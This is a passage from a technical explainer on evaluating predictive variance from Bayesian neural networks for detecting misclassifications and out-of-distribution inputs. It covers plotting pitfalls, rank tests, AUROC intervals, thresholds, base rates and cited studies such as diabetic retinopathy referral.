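Both rules also smooth small groups more. If the two groups have equal spread, the bandwidth for 100 misclassified inputs is 2.5 times as large as for 9,900 correct ones, so the correct group can look more sharply peaked just because it is bigger. Using the same bandwidth for both groups avoids this. In ggplot2, you can set it by passing a number, but seaborn multiplies that number by each group's standard deviation.

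Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2019), in *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions*, tested plots with their default settings. They mixed two Gaussian groups of 15,500 values each and moved the means apart. A statistical test reliably detected two peaks once the means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart, but the violin plot from one R package still showed a single peak.

### Smoothing below zero

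A variance cannot be negative, but a hill centred near zero extends below it. Half of the hill lies below zero for a variance of exactly 0, and 16% does for a variance equal to the bandwidth. The plot then shows impossible values, and the density just above zero is too low, by about half at zero itself. By default, seaborn extends the violin two bandwidths beyond the most extreme values.

Thrun and colleagues found a similar error in municipal tax data limited to values between 1,800 and 6,000. A bean plot, which is a violin with the individual values marked inside, showed density beyond both limits and made the average look like 4,000 when it was 4,300. Kernel estimates also produce spurious bumps in the tail of a skewed distribution, where data are sparse, according to *Local-likelihood transformation kernel density estimation for positive random variables* (2016). In a plot of variances,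 the tail contains the inputs one would flag, and a bump there may come from a single image.

Cutting the violin off at zero hides the impossible negative values but leaves the density just above zero too low. ggplot2 does approximately this by trimming the violin to the range of the data. Reflection corrects the density by adding the mirror image −xᵢ of every value before smoothing, as *Bandwidth Selection for Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2007) describes. On the positive side, this amounts to plotting f(x) + f(−x), which adds the area cut off below zero back above it. ggplot2 applies reflection if the user gives it the bounds, which are 0 and 0.25 for the variance of a single class probability.

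*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic check of whether a density plot represents its data well. For each data value, the check computes the share of the plotted density below it. If the plot represents the data well, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a sample with hard limits at both ends, the check rejected an ordinary density plot because it fit poorly near the limits.

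### Raw or log scale

Variances of probabilities can range from 10⁻⁸ to above 0.1, since softmax compresses differences between confident predictions. On a raw scale most correct predictions collapse into a flat disc at zero. A log scale spreads them out and has no boundary at zero, but it also changes the shape of the violin. If g is the density of the logarithm of x, then, as *Mellin-Meijer-kernel density estimation on ℝ⁺* (2017) notes,

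f(x) = g(log x) / x

At a variance of x, the violin's width on the log scale is its width on the raw scale multiplied by x. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.01, for example, the raw violin is widest at 0 and the log violin is widest at 0.01. Both plots are correct, but a log-scale violin can peak where the raw violin does not.

Taking logs of the variances preserves their order, so it changes neither the AUROC nor the set of inputs above a threshold. But it can mislead readers, because the distance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ looks the same as the distance from 0.001 to 0.1, even though a threshold of 0.01 separates only the second pair. ggplot2 avoids the boundary problem if the user transforms the scale, because it then computes the density after taking logs. If the user transforms the coordinates instead, ggplot2 computes the density before taking logs, and the problem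 remains.

A variance of exactly 0 has no logarithm, so plotting software typically drops it, perhaps with a warning. Such zeros can arise from rounding. In single precision, a two-class network whose logits differ by more than about 17 gives its predicted class a stored probability of exactly 1, and if this happens in every draw, that class's variance is 0. If 4,000 of 9,900 correct predictions have zero variance, the median of the remaining 5,900 is the 70th percentile of the whole group, and the correct predictions look more uncertain than they are. Adding a small constant before taking logs keeps the zeros but puts them in an artificial peak whose position depends on the constant. It seems better to print the share of zeros beside each violin. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest looking for such a pile-up whenever one value makes up more than 2% of the sample.

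### Group sizes

Hintze and Nelson made all their violins equally wide at the widest point, and acknowledged as a weakness that this removes the visual impact of sample size. seaborn and ggplot2 give them equal areas by default, which has the same drawback. Here is an invented test with a flagging threshold of 0.02:

| Group | Inputs | Share above threshold | Inputs above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
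| Correct ID | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |
| Misclassified ID | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| OOD | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 |

Only 60 of the 555 flagged ID inputs (11%) are errors, but violins of equal area make it look as if most are, because the violin for errors has 12 times as much area above the threshold as the violin for correct predictions. Both programs can scale the violins by group size instead, but then the violin for errors is too thin for its shape to be visible.

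### Other ways to plot the same variances

Box plots need no bandwidth and never extend past the data, but their usual rule for outliers doesn't suit variances. It marks every value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, which includes 4.8% of values in an exponential distribution. If the variances of 9,900 correct predictions followed that distribution, the rule would mark about 480 of them as outliers, even though none would be unusual for the distribution.

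A histogram can show counts instead of densities, and its first bin can start exactly at zero. The groups need the same bins, and choosing the bin width poses the same problem as choosing the bandwidth. With counts on a log axis, a group of 100 remains visible next to a group of 9,900.

Säilynoja and colleagues often prefer a quantile dot plot, which shows each group as a fixed number of stacked dots, usually 100, placed at the group's quantiles. The dots stay within the range of the data, and readers can count how many lie above a threshold. Each dot would represent one prediction in the group of errors but 99 in the group of correct predictions.

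Violin plots can make sparse data look dense, according to the textbook chapter *Visualizing many distributions at once*. Plotting every input as a point guards against this and makes small groups look small. With 9,900 points, however, the marks overlap. Jitter, which shifts points sideways at random, reduces the overlap, but Correll (2023) advises against it in *Teru Teru Bōzu* because it rearranges the whole picture and carries no information. He prefers thin, partly transparent lines at the exact values, next to a density curve and a summary mark, so that each component can show what another misses.

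A cumulative curve, which gives the share of a group at or below each variance, is probably the most useful plot for choosing a threshold. It needs no bandwidth, and exact zeros appear as a jump at the left edge. The flagged share is one minus the curve's height at the threshold. In the invented test, the three curves would have heights of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 at a variance of 0.02. Two peaks are harder to recognise in a cumulative curve than in a violin plot, so it helps to show both.

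### Laying out the three groups

Correctly classified ID inputs, misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs should each have their own violin on a shared axis. Merging the two ID groups gives the right reference for OOD detection, but hides how variance differs between correct predictions and errors. If errors and OOD inputs are merged, readers can't tell which of them the variance detects. Near and far OOD sets also need separate violins, because the shape of a pooled violin depends on how many images come from each set.

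The label under each violin should give the group size. A line across all the violins should mark the threshold, with the share of each group above it printed on the plot. It helps to say how the threshold was chosen, because one tuned on the plotted inputs will appear to work better than it would on new inputs. The caption must also state whether the score is the variance of probabilities or of logits, how it was combined across classes, and how many draws were used.

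Someone chose how many OOD images to put in the test, so a user can't infer from the 1,400 flagged OOD inputs in the table how often a flag will be right in practice.

### A case from sleep medicine

Qin, Chen and colleagues published such a plot in *Multimodal physiological signal learning for clinical sleep respiratory event recognition* (September 2026). Their network labels 30-second segments of overnight recordings as normal or as containing a breathing event, such as a pause in breathing. They split the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested each network on the fold left out of its training. The figure has violins for correct and misclassified segments, for two models and two datasets, with individual points and a line for the central tendency. All its results come from one fold, which the researchers call "representative", and they describe the figure as supplementary evidence.

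Misclassified segments generally had higher uncertainty with both models and on both datasets. But Qin and colleagues never define the "uncertainty scores" in the plot, and they describe no draws from a posterior. They mention dropout only as a training setting. The score could be the entropy of a single prediction. With two classes, that entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, which is also where a classifier with accurate probabilities is most often wrong. Misclassified segments would then tend to score higher even though the score doesn't measure variance over weights, so the figure cannot count as evidence that predictive variance signals misclassifications.

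The new model's errors also had lower uncertainty than the baseline's. Qin and colleagues see a more organised pattern of confidence, but an uncertainty threshold chosen for the baseline might flag fewer of the new model's errors.

Qin and colleagues give no group sizes for the figure. The clinical dataset has 54,370 segments from 83 patients, so an average fold has about 10,900 segments, of which roughly 2,800 would be misclassified at the reported accuracy of 74.33%. The fold's segments come from only about 17 patients, and segments from the same patient are likely to resemble one another. To compare their model's accuracy with a competitor's, Qin and colleagues pooled all five folds and repeatedly resampled whole patients. They could have used the same procedure to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in uncertainty.

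### What a plot cannot settle

Readers will find it hard to judge from a violin plot how well the variance ranks errors above correct predictions. Suppose the variances of correct and incorrect predictions follow exponential distributions with means a and b, respectively. The AUROC is then b / (a + b). If the mean for errors is twice as high, the AUROC is only 0.67, and an AUROC of 0.95 requires a mean 19 times as high. On a log scale, the two violins have the same shape in both cases, with the one for errors shifted upward.

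The outline also has no error bars, so both violins look equally precise. In the invented test, 60% of the 100 errors were above the threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. For the share of correct predictions above the threshold, the interval is only about 4.6% to 5.4%. Effect sizes and tests can quantify the ranking advantage and this sampling error, provided they account for any dependence between inputs.

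Measuring variation between training runs requires training more networks. A new run changes the variances and which inputs the network misclassifies, so some inputs move between groups. Plotting one AUROC per run would show how much the separation varies. If five runs had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, a violin plot of a single run could show a faint separation or a clear one, depending on which run the author picked.

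## How is a difference in variance between groups tested?

The Mann-Whitney test checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the member of the group expected to be higher has the higher value, with each tie counted as half a pair.

Suppose a network classifies eight in-distribution (ID) inputs, with these predictive variances:

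| Group | Variances |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 |
| Incorrect | 0.03, 0.08, 0.12 |

The error with variance 0.12 ranks above all five correct predictions. The error with variance 0.08 ranks above four of them, and the error with variance 0.03 ranks above three and ties with one. Counting the tie as half, U = 5 + 4 + 3.5 = 12.5, out of 5 × 3 = 15 pairs.

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.83 here. The curve plots the share of errors with variance above a threshold against the share of correct predictions above it, as the threshold is lowered through all the variances.

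To see why the area equals U divided by the number of pairs, take m correct predictions and n errors. Each time the threshold passes a correct prediction, the curve moves 1/m to the right. Its height at that point is the share of errors with a higher variance than this correct prediction. The strip under the step therefore has the area

(1/m) × (number of errors with a higher variance) / n

Adding up the strips for all m correct predictions counts every pair in which the error is higher, so

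AUROC = U / (mn)

At a tie, the curve rises diagonally, which adds half a pair. In the example, the five strips are each 1/5 wide and have average heights of 1/3, 5/6, 1, 1 and 1, so their total area is again 0.83.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, checked this equivalence on 109 CT scans that a reader had rated from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The area under the curve and the share of correctly ordered pairs were both 0.893. The equivalence holds for distributions of any shape, which is useful for variances because they are so skewed.

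### Why a small p-value is not enough

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here is that both groups have the same distribution of variances, so any three of the eight inputs were equally likely to be the errors. Of the 56 ways to choose three inputs from eight, five give a U of 12.5 or more, and another five give a U at least as far below the expected value of 7.5. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/56, or 0.18, so an AUROC of 0.83 from eight inputs is weak evidence that the groups differ.

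With large groups the opposite happens. According to *Mann-Whitney test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, U has mean mn/2 and variance mn(m + n + 1)/12 under the null hypothesis and is approximately normal in large samples. Dividing by mn gives an AUROC with mean 0.5 and standard deviation

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 5,000 inputs in each group, the standard deviation of the AUROC under the null hypothesis is 0.0058. An AUROC of 0.52 is therefore 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and the p-value is about 0.0005.

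That is strong evidence of a tiny difference. If both groups were normal with equal spread on some scale, a threshold that flags 5% of correct predictions would flag only 5.8% of errors. The AUROC needed for p < 0.05 is about 0.61 with 50 inputs per group, 0.54 with 500 and 0.51 with 5,000. Standard image test sets have thousands of inputs, so almost any real difference in an OOD comparison will be statistically significant.

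### What other tests detect

Welch's t-test compares the means of the two groups and allows them to have different spreads. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves. On the eight variances, the tests use these quantities:

| Test | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney | Order of the values | Errors higher in 12.5 of 15 pairs |
| Welch | Means | Errors higher by 0.041, or 1.3 standard errors |
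| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Cumulative curves | Gap of 0.6 at a variance of 0.02 |

If the highest variance were 0.24 instead of 0.12, U and the gap would stay the same. The difference in means would almost double, but the variances on the errors would also be more spread out, so Welch's statistic would fall from 1.3 to 1.2. Thus a higher variance on an error can weaken the evidence from Welch's test.

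The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is the largest difference that any threshold gives between the share of errors flagged and the share of correct predictions flagged. On these data the gap is 0.6, reached at a threshold just above 0.02, which flags all three errors and 40% of the correct predictions.

This test can also detect differences that the Mann-Whitney test misses. Suppose all correct predictions have variances near 0.01. Half of the errors have variances near 0.001, because every draw of the weights favours the same wrong label, and the other half have variances near 0.1. The AUROC is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.05 flags half of the errors and no correct predictions.

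Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, recommends Welch's test for large samples, even with heavily skewed data. He repeatedly drew 1,000 values from each of two skewed distributions with the same mean and the same median but standard deviations that differed by 10%. The Mann-Whitney test gave p < 0.05 in 99% of the repetitions, and Welch's test did so in 5.1%, close to the 5% expected when the means are equal. The Mann-Whitney test did detect a real difference in ranking, because a random value from one distribution exceeded a random value from the other 56% of the time.

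Fagerland's advice makes sense for medical studies that compare averages, but flagging inputs by variance depends on how they rank, which a difference in means can misrepresent. In Toure and Stephens's intensive-care test, for example, summed variance had the largest increase in its mean but the lowest AUROC. The Mann-Whitney test therefore seems the better default for variances. Its usual p-value can be wrong when the groups differ in spread and size but neither tends to have higher values. The Brunner-Munzel test corrects for this.

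A permutation test works with any measure of difference. One computes the measure on the real groups, shuffles the group labels many times, and recomputes it after each shuffle. If k of B shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Counting all 56 ways to choose three errors was a complete permutation test based on U. Using the difference in means instead of U gives a p-value of 16/56, or 0.29.

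Calignano, Perugini and colleagues (2026), in *How do my distributions differ?*, compare two distributions by the overlap between their density curves. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Their example compares the reaction times of 29 people to common and rare words. The overlap was 0.64, with a permutation p-value of 24/3,001, or 0.008, whereas a t-test on the means gave a p-value of 0.16.

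They also simulated pairs of distributions that differed in mean, spread, skewness or several of these. Tests of means and ranks often missed the differences, even with 500 values per group. The overlap test reached good power (the chance of detecting a real difference) with about 50 values per group, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with about 100. But many of these differences were in shape alone. An overlap of 0.64 doesn't show which group is higher, and we need to know that to flag high variance. The overlap also depends on smoothed densities, so it has the same problem near zero as a violin plot.

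### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

AUROC is already an effect size, meaning it measures how large a difference is rather than how sure we are that it exists. Some papers rescale it to 2 × AUROC − 1, the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. In the small example it is 0.67. Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by a standard deviation, is less suitable because a few very high variances can change both the means and the standard deviation.

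An effect size needs a confidence interval. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of an AUROC θ as

√([θ(1 − θ) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn))

Q₁ is the probability that two random errors both have a higher variance than one random correct prediction. Q₂ is the probability that one random error has a higher variance than two random correct predictions. These terms are necessary because each input appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. For the CT scans, the standard error was 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.96.

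If both groups follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For an AUROC of 0.8 computed from 100 errors and 9,900 correct predictions, the standard error is 0.027, so the interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85. Ten times as many correct predictions would barely change this interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of errors. With 1,000 errors and 9,000 correct predictions, the standard error would be 0.009. An accurate network makes few errors, so its AUROC for misclassification detection is hard to measure precisely.

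The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. It draws inputs from the test set with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two scores on the same inputs, such as variance and mutual information, one should compute both AUROCs on each resampled set and take the difference. Sampling error that affects both scores then largely cancels.

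### Correlated inputs

These calculations treat each input as independent, but images from one patient, frames from one video and crops of one photograph provide less information than the same number of unrelated images.

As a rough guide, N inputs in clusters of k, with correlation ρ within a cluster, carry as much information about an average as

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent inputs. Suppose each group of 5,000 images comes from 50 patients with 100 images each, no patient is in both groups, and the correlation is 0.5. Each group is then worth about 99 independent images. The p-value for an AUROC of 0.52 rises from 0.0005 to about 0.6.

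The ordinary bootstrap has the same problem when it resamples single images. In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 animals with six measurements each and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true AUROC. The ordinary bootstrap intervals contained it only 55% to 65% of the time when nearly all the random variation was between animals, and 74% to 82% of the time when a little under half was.

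A cluster bootstrap resamples whole animals and keeps all of each animal's measurements. Its intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time in every setting, but they are not always wider than ordinary intervals. On real blood tests from 72 pigs, the cluster interval was 0.041 wide and the ordinary one 0.042.

Medical imaging researchers already use this method. *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours* included several lesions from some patients, so it resampled whole patients 1,000 times to get an interval for its AUROC. Resampling whole patients also works for predictive variance, even if a patient has both correct and incorrect predictions.

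### Repeated training runs

A test on one network's inputs supports a claim about that network. It can't establish that a method such as MC dropout generally gives higher variance on errors, because the difference in variance between errors and correct predictions changes from one training run to another. All the inputs share the same weights, so one unusual ensemble member can affect thousands of variances at once. Resampling the inputs doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

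For a claim about a method, each training run counts as one observation. Suppose five runs of two methods give these AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.84, 0.78, 0.83, 0.80 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.79, 0.77, 0.82, 0.78, 0.79 | 0.79 |

Welch's test on the ten AUROCs gives a p-value of about 0.19, and the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.01 to 0.05. With 5,000 inputs per group, comparing the best run of A with the worst run of B would make the difference look highly significant.

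The number of runs is often small. Hofman and colleagues, for example, report means over three runs in their *probly* benchmark. If s is the standard deviation between runs, a 95% interval for the mean extends 2.5s to either side with three runs and 1.2s with five, so two more runs halve its width. If two scores use the same trained networks, testing the differences between them within each run is better. A gain of 0.005 that appears in every run can be more convincing than a gain of 0.02 that appears in only some.

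The same reasoning applies to OOD datasets. Ten thousand pictures of house numbers can give a precise AUROC for house numbers, but they are only one kind of unfamiliar input. A claim about OOD inputs in general needs several datasets of different kinds, and the spread of AUROCs across them may matter more than the sampling error within each.

### A t-test within one input

In *Contextual Dropout*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a t-test to decide whether the network is certain about a single input, rather than to compare groups. For image classification, they draw several predictions for the input, compute the difference in probability between the two most likely classes in each, and test whether the average difference is zero. They count the network as certain if the p-value is below a cutoff such as 0.05.

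The four draws for the cat picture in the variance calculation above can serve as an example. The differences between "cat" and "dog" were 0.3, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so

t = 0.25 / (0.25 / √4) = 2

This gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the prediction counts as uncertain. If 20 draws had the same mean and standard deviation, t would be about 4.4 and the p-value below 0.001, so the prediction would count as certain even though the draws disagreed just as much. With enough draws, any difference between the two averages becomes significant. The test therefore measures how well the draws determine which class has the higher average probability, while predictive variance measures how much the draws differ.

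Fan and colleagues then calculate PAvPU, the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Calling every prediction certain would give a PAvPU equal to the network's accuracy, so PAvPU needs to be read alongside accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one version of their method had a PAvPU of 81.6% and an accuracy of 80.9%.

### From ranking to flagging

A high AUROC means that variance ranks inputs well on average over all thresholds, but flagging inputs in practice uses a single threshold. Papers on OOD detection therefore often report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive.

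- *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive. In that paper, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.
- *What Information Matters?* (2026) and the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) define it as the share of ID inputs flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

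The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same variances. Suppose ID and OOD variances follow exponential distributions, and the OOD mean is four times the ID mean. The AUROC is then 0.8. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 53% of OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 53% under one definition. A threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs also flags 81% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is 81% under the other.

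*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by reporting the share of OOD inputs detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. That share is 47% in this example, which equals one minus the first version of FPR95.

A practical threshold is the 95th percentile of the variances of a separate set of ID inputs. Setting it requires no OOD data, and about 5% of new ID inputs will have variances above it if they come from the same distribution. If that set contains 1,000 independent inputs, the actual rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

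Training inputs are unsuitable for setting the threshold because training has already reduced their variance. With the linearised projected posterior of Miani and colleagues, for example, the threshold would be zero and would flag nearly every new image.

A threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs also limits how many errors it can catch. If the network misclassifies 10% of ID inputs, even a perfect ranking catches only half of the errors. Choosing a threshold for misclassification detection requires labelled ID inputs and a decision about how many correct predictions it is acceptable to flag. The right threshold for detecting errors can therefore differ from the right one for detecting OOD inputs.

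### Base rates

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The threshold flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and it catches half of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 50 of the 545 flags, or 9%, are right. The result depends strongly on how common OOD inputs are:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
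| 50% | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 53% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |

The variance separates the groups equally well in every row, so the AUROC is the same. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for OOD detection in reinforcement learning, treats ranking and false alarms at a working threshold separately. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the flag catches half of them, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.5% for half of the flags to be right.

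Whether 9% is good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A person who reviews 545 flagged images to find 50 unfamiliar ones may be satisfied, because checking 545 random images would find only about five. A system that shuts down a machine at every flag would be useless, because most of the shutdowns would be false alarms.

Precision-recall curves show this dependence on the base rate. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the target group that is flagged. For the eight variances, lowering the threshold flags the three errors at precisions of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5. Averaging these gives 0.76, which is one estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). A useless score would have a precision of about 3/8, the share of errors in the set.

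*What Information Matters?* recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, because a high AUROC can then make detection look better than it is. But AUPR depends on the base rate in the test set, so measuring it on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs won't reveal the problem in the 1% row.

AUPR also depends on which class is treated as positive. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) reports one AUPR with correct predictions as positive and another with errors as positive. For a network with 95% accuracy, a score unrelated to correctness gives an AUPR of about 0.95 when correct predictions are positive and about 0.05 when errors are. An AUPR of 0.95 is therefore impressive only when errors are the positive class.

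AUPR puts more weight on the highest scores than AUROC does, so the two can give different results. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the CUSUM detector had an AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than chance, but an AUPR of 0.556 against a chance level of about 0.5. This can happen if some unusual inputs score very high and others very low, as in the example with two kinds of errors.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction withholds the most uncertain predictions and measures accuracy on the rest. Here is the result for the eight inputs, of which five are correct:

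| Predictions withheld | Highest variance kept | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 5/8 = 63% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 5/7 = 71% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 4/6 = 67% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3/3 = 100% |

Accuracy falls at the second step because the prediction with a variance of 0.10 was correct. The two predictions at 0.03 are tied, so the last step withholds both. Withholding at random would leave accuracy at 63% on average. With a perfect ranking, accuracy would reach 100% after withholding three predictions.

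A curve of these accuracies shows how many predictions a network must withhold to reach a target accuracy. To reach 80% accuracy, this network must withhold three of its eight predictions. Like precision, the curve depends on the mix of inputs, so a user who expects OOD inputs needs to include them in a realistic proportion when computing the curve.

Hofman and colleagues summarise the curve by its area, with the withheld share running from zero to almost one. The area depends on both the accuracy of the network and the quality of the ranking. A network with 95% accuracy and a useless variance score gets an area of 0.95, and so does a network with 70% accuracy whose variance ranks every error above every correct prediction. The variance itself can be judged by comparing scores on the same network, or by reporting the accuracy and the AUROC alongside the area.

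### Keeping the OOD test set out of tuning

An OOD test set represents inputs that nobody anticipated. If researchers use it to choose the threshold, the dropout rate or the rule for combining classes, the result no longer measures performance on unexpected inputs.

Part of the problem is chance. If someone tries 20 unrelated, useless scores on 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs, each AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the highest will average about 0.58. A larger test set reduces this effect.

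A score tuned on images of house numbers may rely on something particular to them, such as their large, simple shapes, and then fail on medical scans. Adding more house numbers won't fix this. Splitting them into a tuning half and a test half doesn't help either, because both halves contain the same kind of input.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whether high or low variance indicates an OOD input. If variance is lower on some OOD set than on ID inputs, the AUROC might be 0.3, and flagging low variance instead would raise it to 0.7. But the reversed flag would miss OOD inputs with high variance, so it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know which kind of OOD input will come next.

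Researchers can avoid most of these problems by setting the threshold on separate ID data. If they need OOD examples to choose between scores, they can tune on one collection and report results on collections of a different kind, which they don't use until every choice is final.

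## Is variance higher for incorrect predictions than for correct ones?

On ordinary test inputs, predictive variance is usually higher on average for incorrect predictions than for correct ones. But errors also tend to have average probabilities near the decision boundary, where the variance of a probability is larger regardless of whether the prediction is correct. Higher variance on errors therefore doesn't prove that disagreement between posterior draws adds information beyond the average prediction.

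### A direct test on digits and clothing

Däubener and Fischer compared the variances of correct and incorrect predictions under two training objectives. Both objectives train a distribution q over the weights, and both subtract λ times the divergence between q and the prior. They differ in how they reward a good fit to a training label y:

- Variational inference uses E_q[log p(y | x, w)].
- Maximum likelihood uses log E_q[p(y | x, w)].

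Suppose two draws assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true label. Variational inference averages the logarithms, which gives −1.20, while maximum likelihood takes the logarithm of the average, which gives −0.69. If both draws had assigned 0.5, both objectives would give −0.69. So only variational inference penalises the disagreement itself, which may explain why predictive variance was higher with maximum likelihood.

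The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 units, and were trained on MNIST digits and on FashionMNIST clothing. Each setting was repeated with ten random seeds, and the score was the largest variance across the classes over 100 weight draws per test image. Misclassified images had higher variance than correctly classified ones with both objectives and on both datasets, and the difference was clearer with maximum likelihood. The accuracies imply about 260 to 270 errors per network on MNIST and 1,400 to 1,460 on FashionMNIST, so the groups were reasonably large. However, the results are given as plots without an AUROC, so it's hard to say how well a variance threshold would work.

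The result also comes from a single setting, λ = 1, which was not the most accurate. Lowering λ to 0.1 raised accuracy on FashionMNIST from 85.4% to 89.5% under variational inference, but it also reduced predictive variance. Tuning λ for accuracy would therefore lower the variance, and Däubener and Fischer did not check how well the lower variance separates errors from correct predictions.

They then tested the λ = 1 networks on 10,000 images from notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. These are the AUROCs for telling the letters from all the in-distribution (ID) test images:

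| Training data | Objective | Variance | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Maximum likelihood | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 0.955 | 0.932 |
| FashionMNIST | Maximum likelihood | 0.873 | 0.814 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational inference | 0.876 | 0.756 |

With maximum likelihood, variance distinguished incorrect predictions from correct ones more clearly, but the variance AUROC for letters barely changed. Raising variance similarly on test images and letters doesn't improve their ranking. Variance did better than entropy on FashionMNIST, perhaps because many clothing images are ambiguous and have high entropy even when the draws agree.

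### Referring uncertain scans to a doctor

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They scored each image by the standard deviation of its disease probability over 100 MC dropout draws, which ranks images in the same order as the variance. On 53,576 test images from a Kaggle competition, incorrect predictions had higher uncertainty than correct ones. For example, an image with an average probability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14 was correctly labelled healthy, while one with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27 was wrongly labelled diseased.

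Referring the most uncertain 20% of images to a doctor raised accuracy from about 87% on all images to at least 90% on the rest. At 87% accuracy, the network makes about 7,000 errors. If accuracy on the 42,900 images not referred is 90%, they include about 4,300 of those errors, and the 10,700 referred images include the other 2,700. By this estimate, which uses rounded figures, about one in four referred predictions was wrong, compared with one in ten of the others. The referred images included just under 40% of the errors, compared with the 20% expected from random referral.

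Leibig and colleagues also measured how well the disease probability ranked diseased images above healthy ones. This AUROC concerns the diagnosis, not the detection of errors. It rose steadily as they referred more images, including on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 retinal images:

| Test images | Disease to detect | No referral | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
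| Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Many of the uncertain images were understandably hard to classify. The most uncertain came mainly from the two disease grades on either side of the boundary between healthy and diseased. Nearly 20% of the images referred for having a standard deviation above 0.2 belonged to patients whose two eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of the remaining images.

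The variance was less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Leibig and colleagues ran the networks on 49,101 ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Average uncertainty was highest for these photographs, especially with networks trained to detect moderate disease, but it was also high for many retinal images, so the two were hard to distinguish. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, distinguished them better. It was trained on the disease network's internal features of retinal images, and its reconstruction errors were clearly larger for the photographs.

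Average uncertainty was lowest on Messidor, even though those images came from a different collection than the training data. This was appropriate for detecting errors, since the networks did better on Messidor than on the Kaggle images. But to signal the change in data source, uncertainty would have had to be higher on Messidor.

### Confident errors

Predictive variance can't reveal an error if nearly all the draws give the same wrong answer with similar probabilities. Posch, Steinbrener and Pilz (2019), in *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, counted errors of roughly this kind. They trained a variational network on MNIST and made 100 draws for each of the 10,000 test images. For each class they computed a 95% credible interval, the middle 95% of its probabilities across the draws. They called a prediction certain if the predicted class's interval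 did not overlap any other class's interval.

| | Certain | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,609 | 297 |
| Wrong | 14 | 80 |

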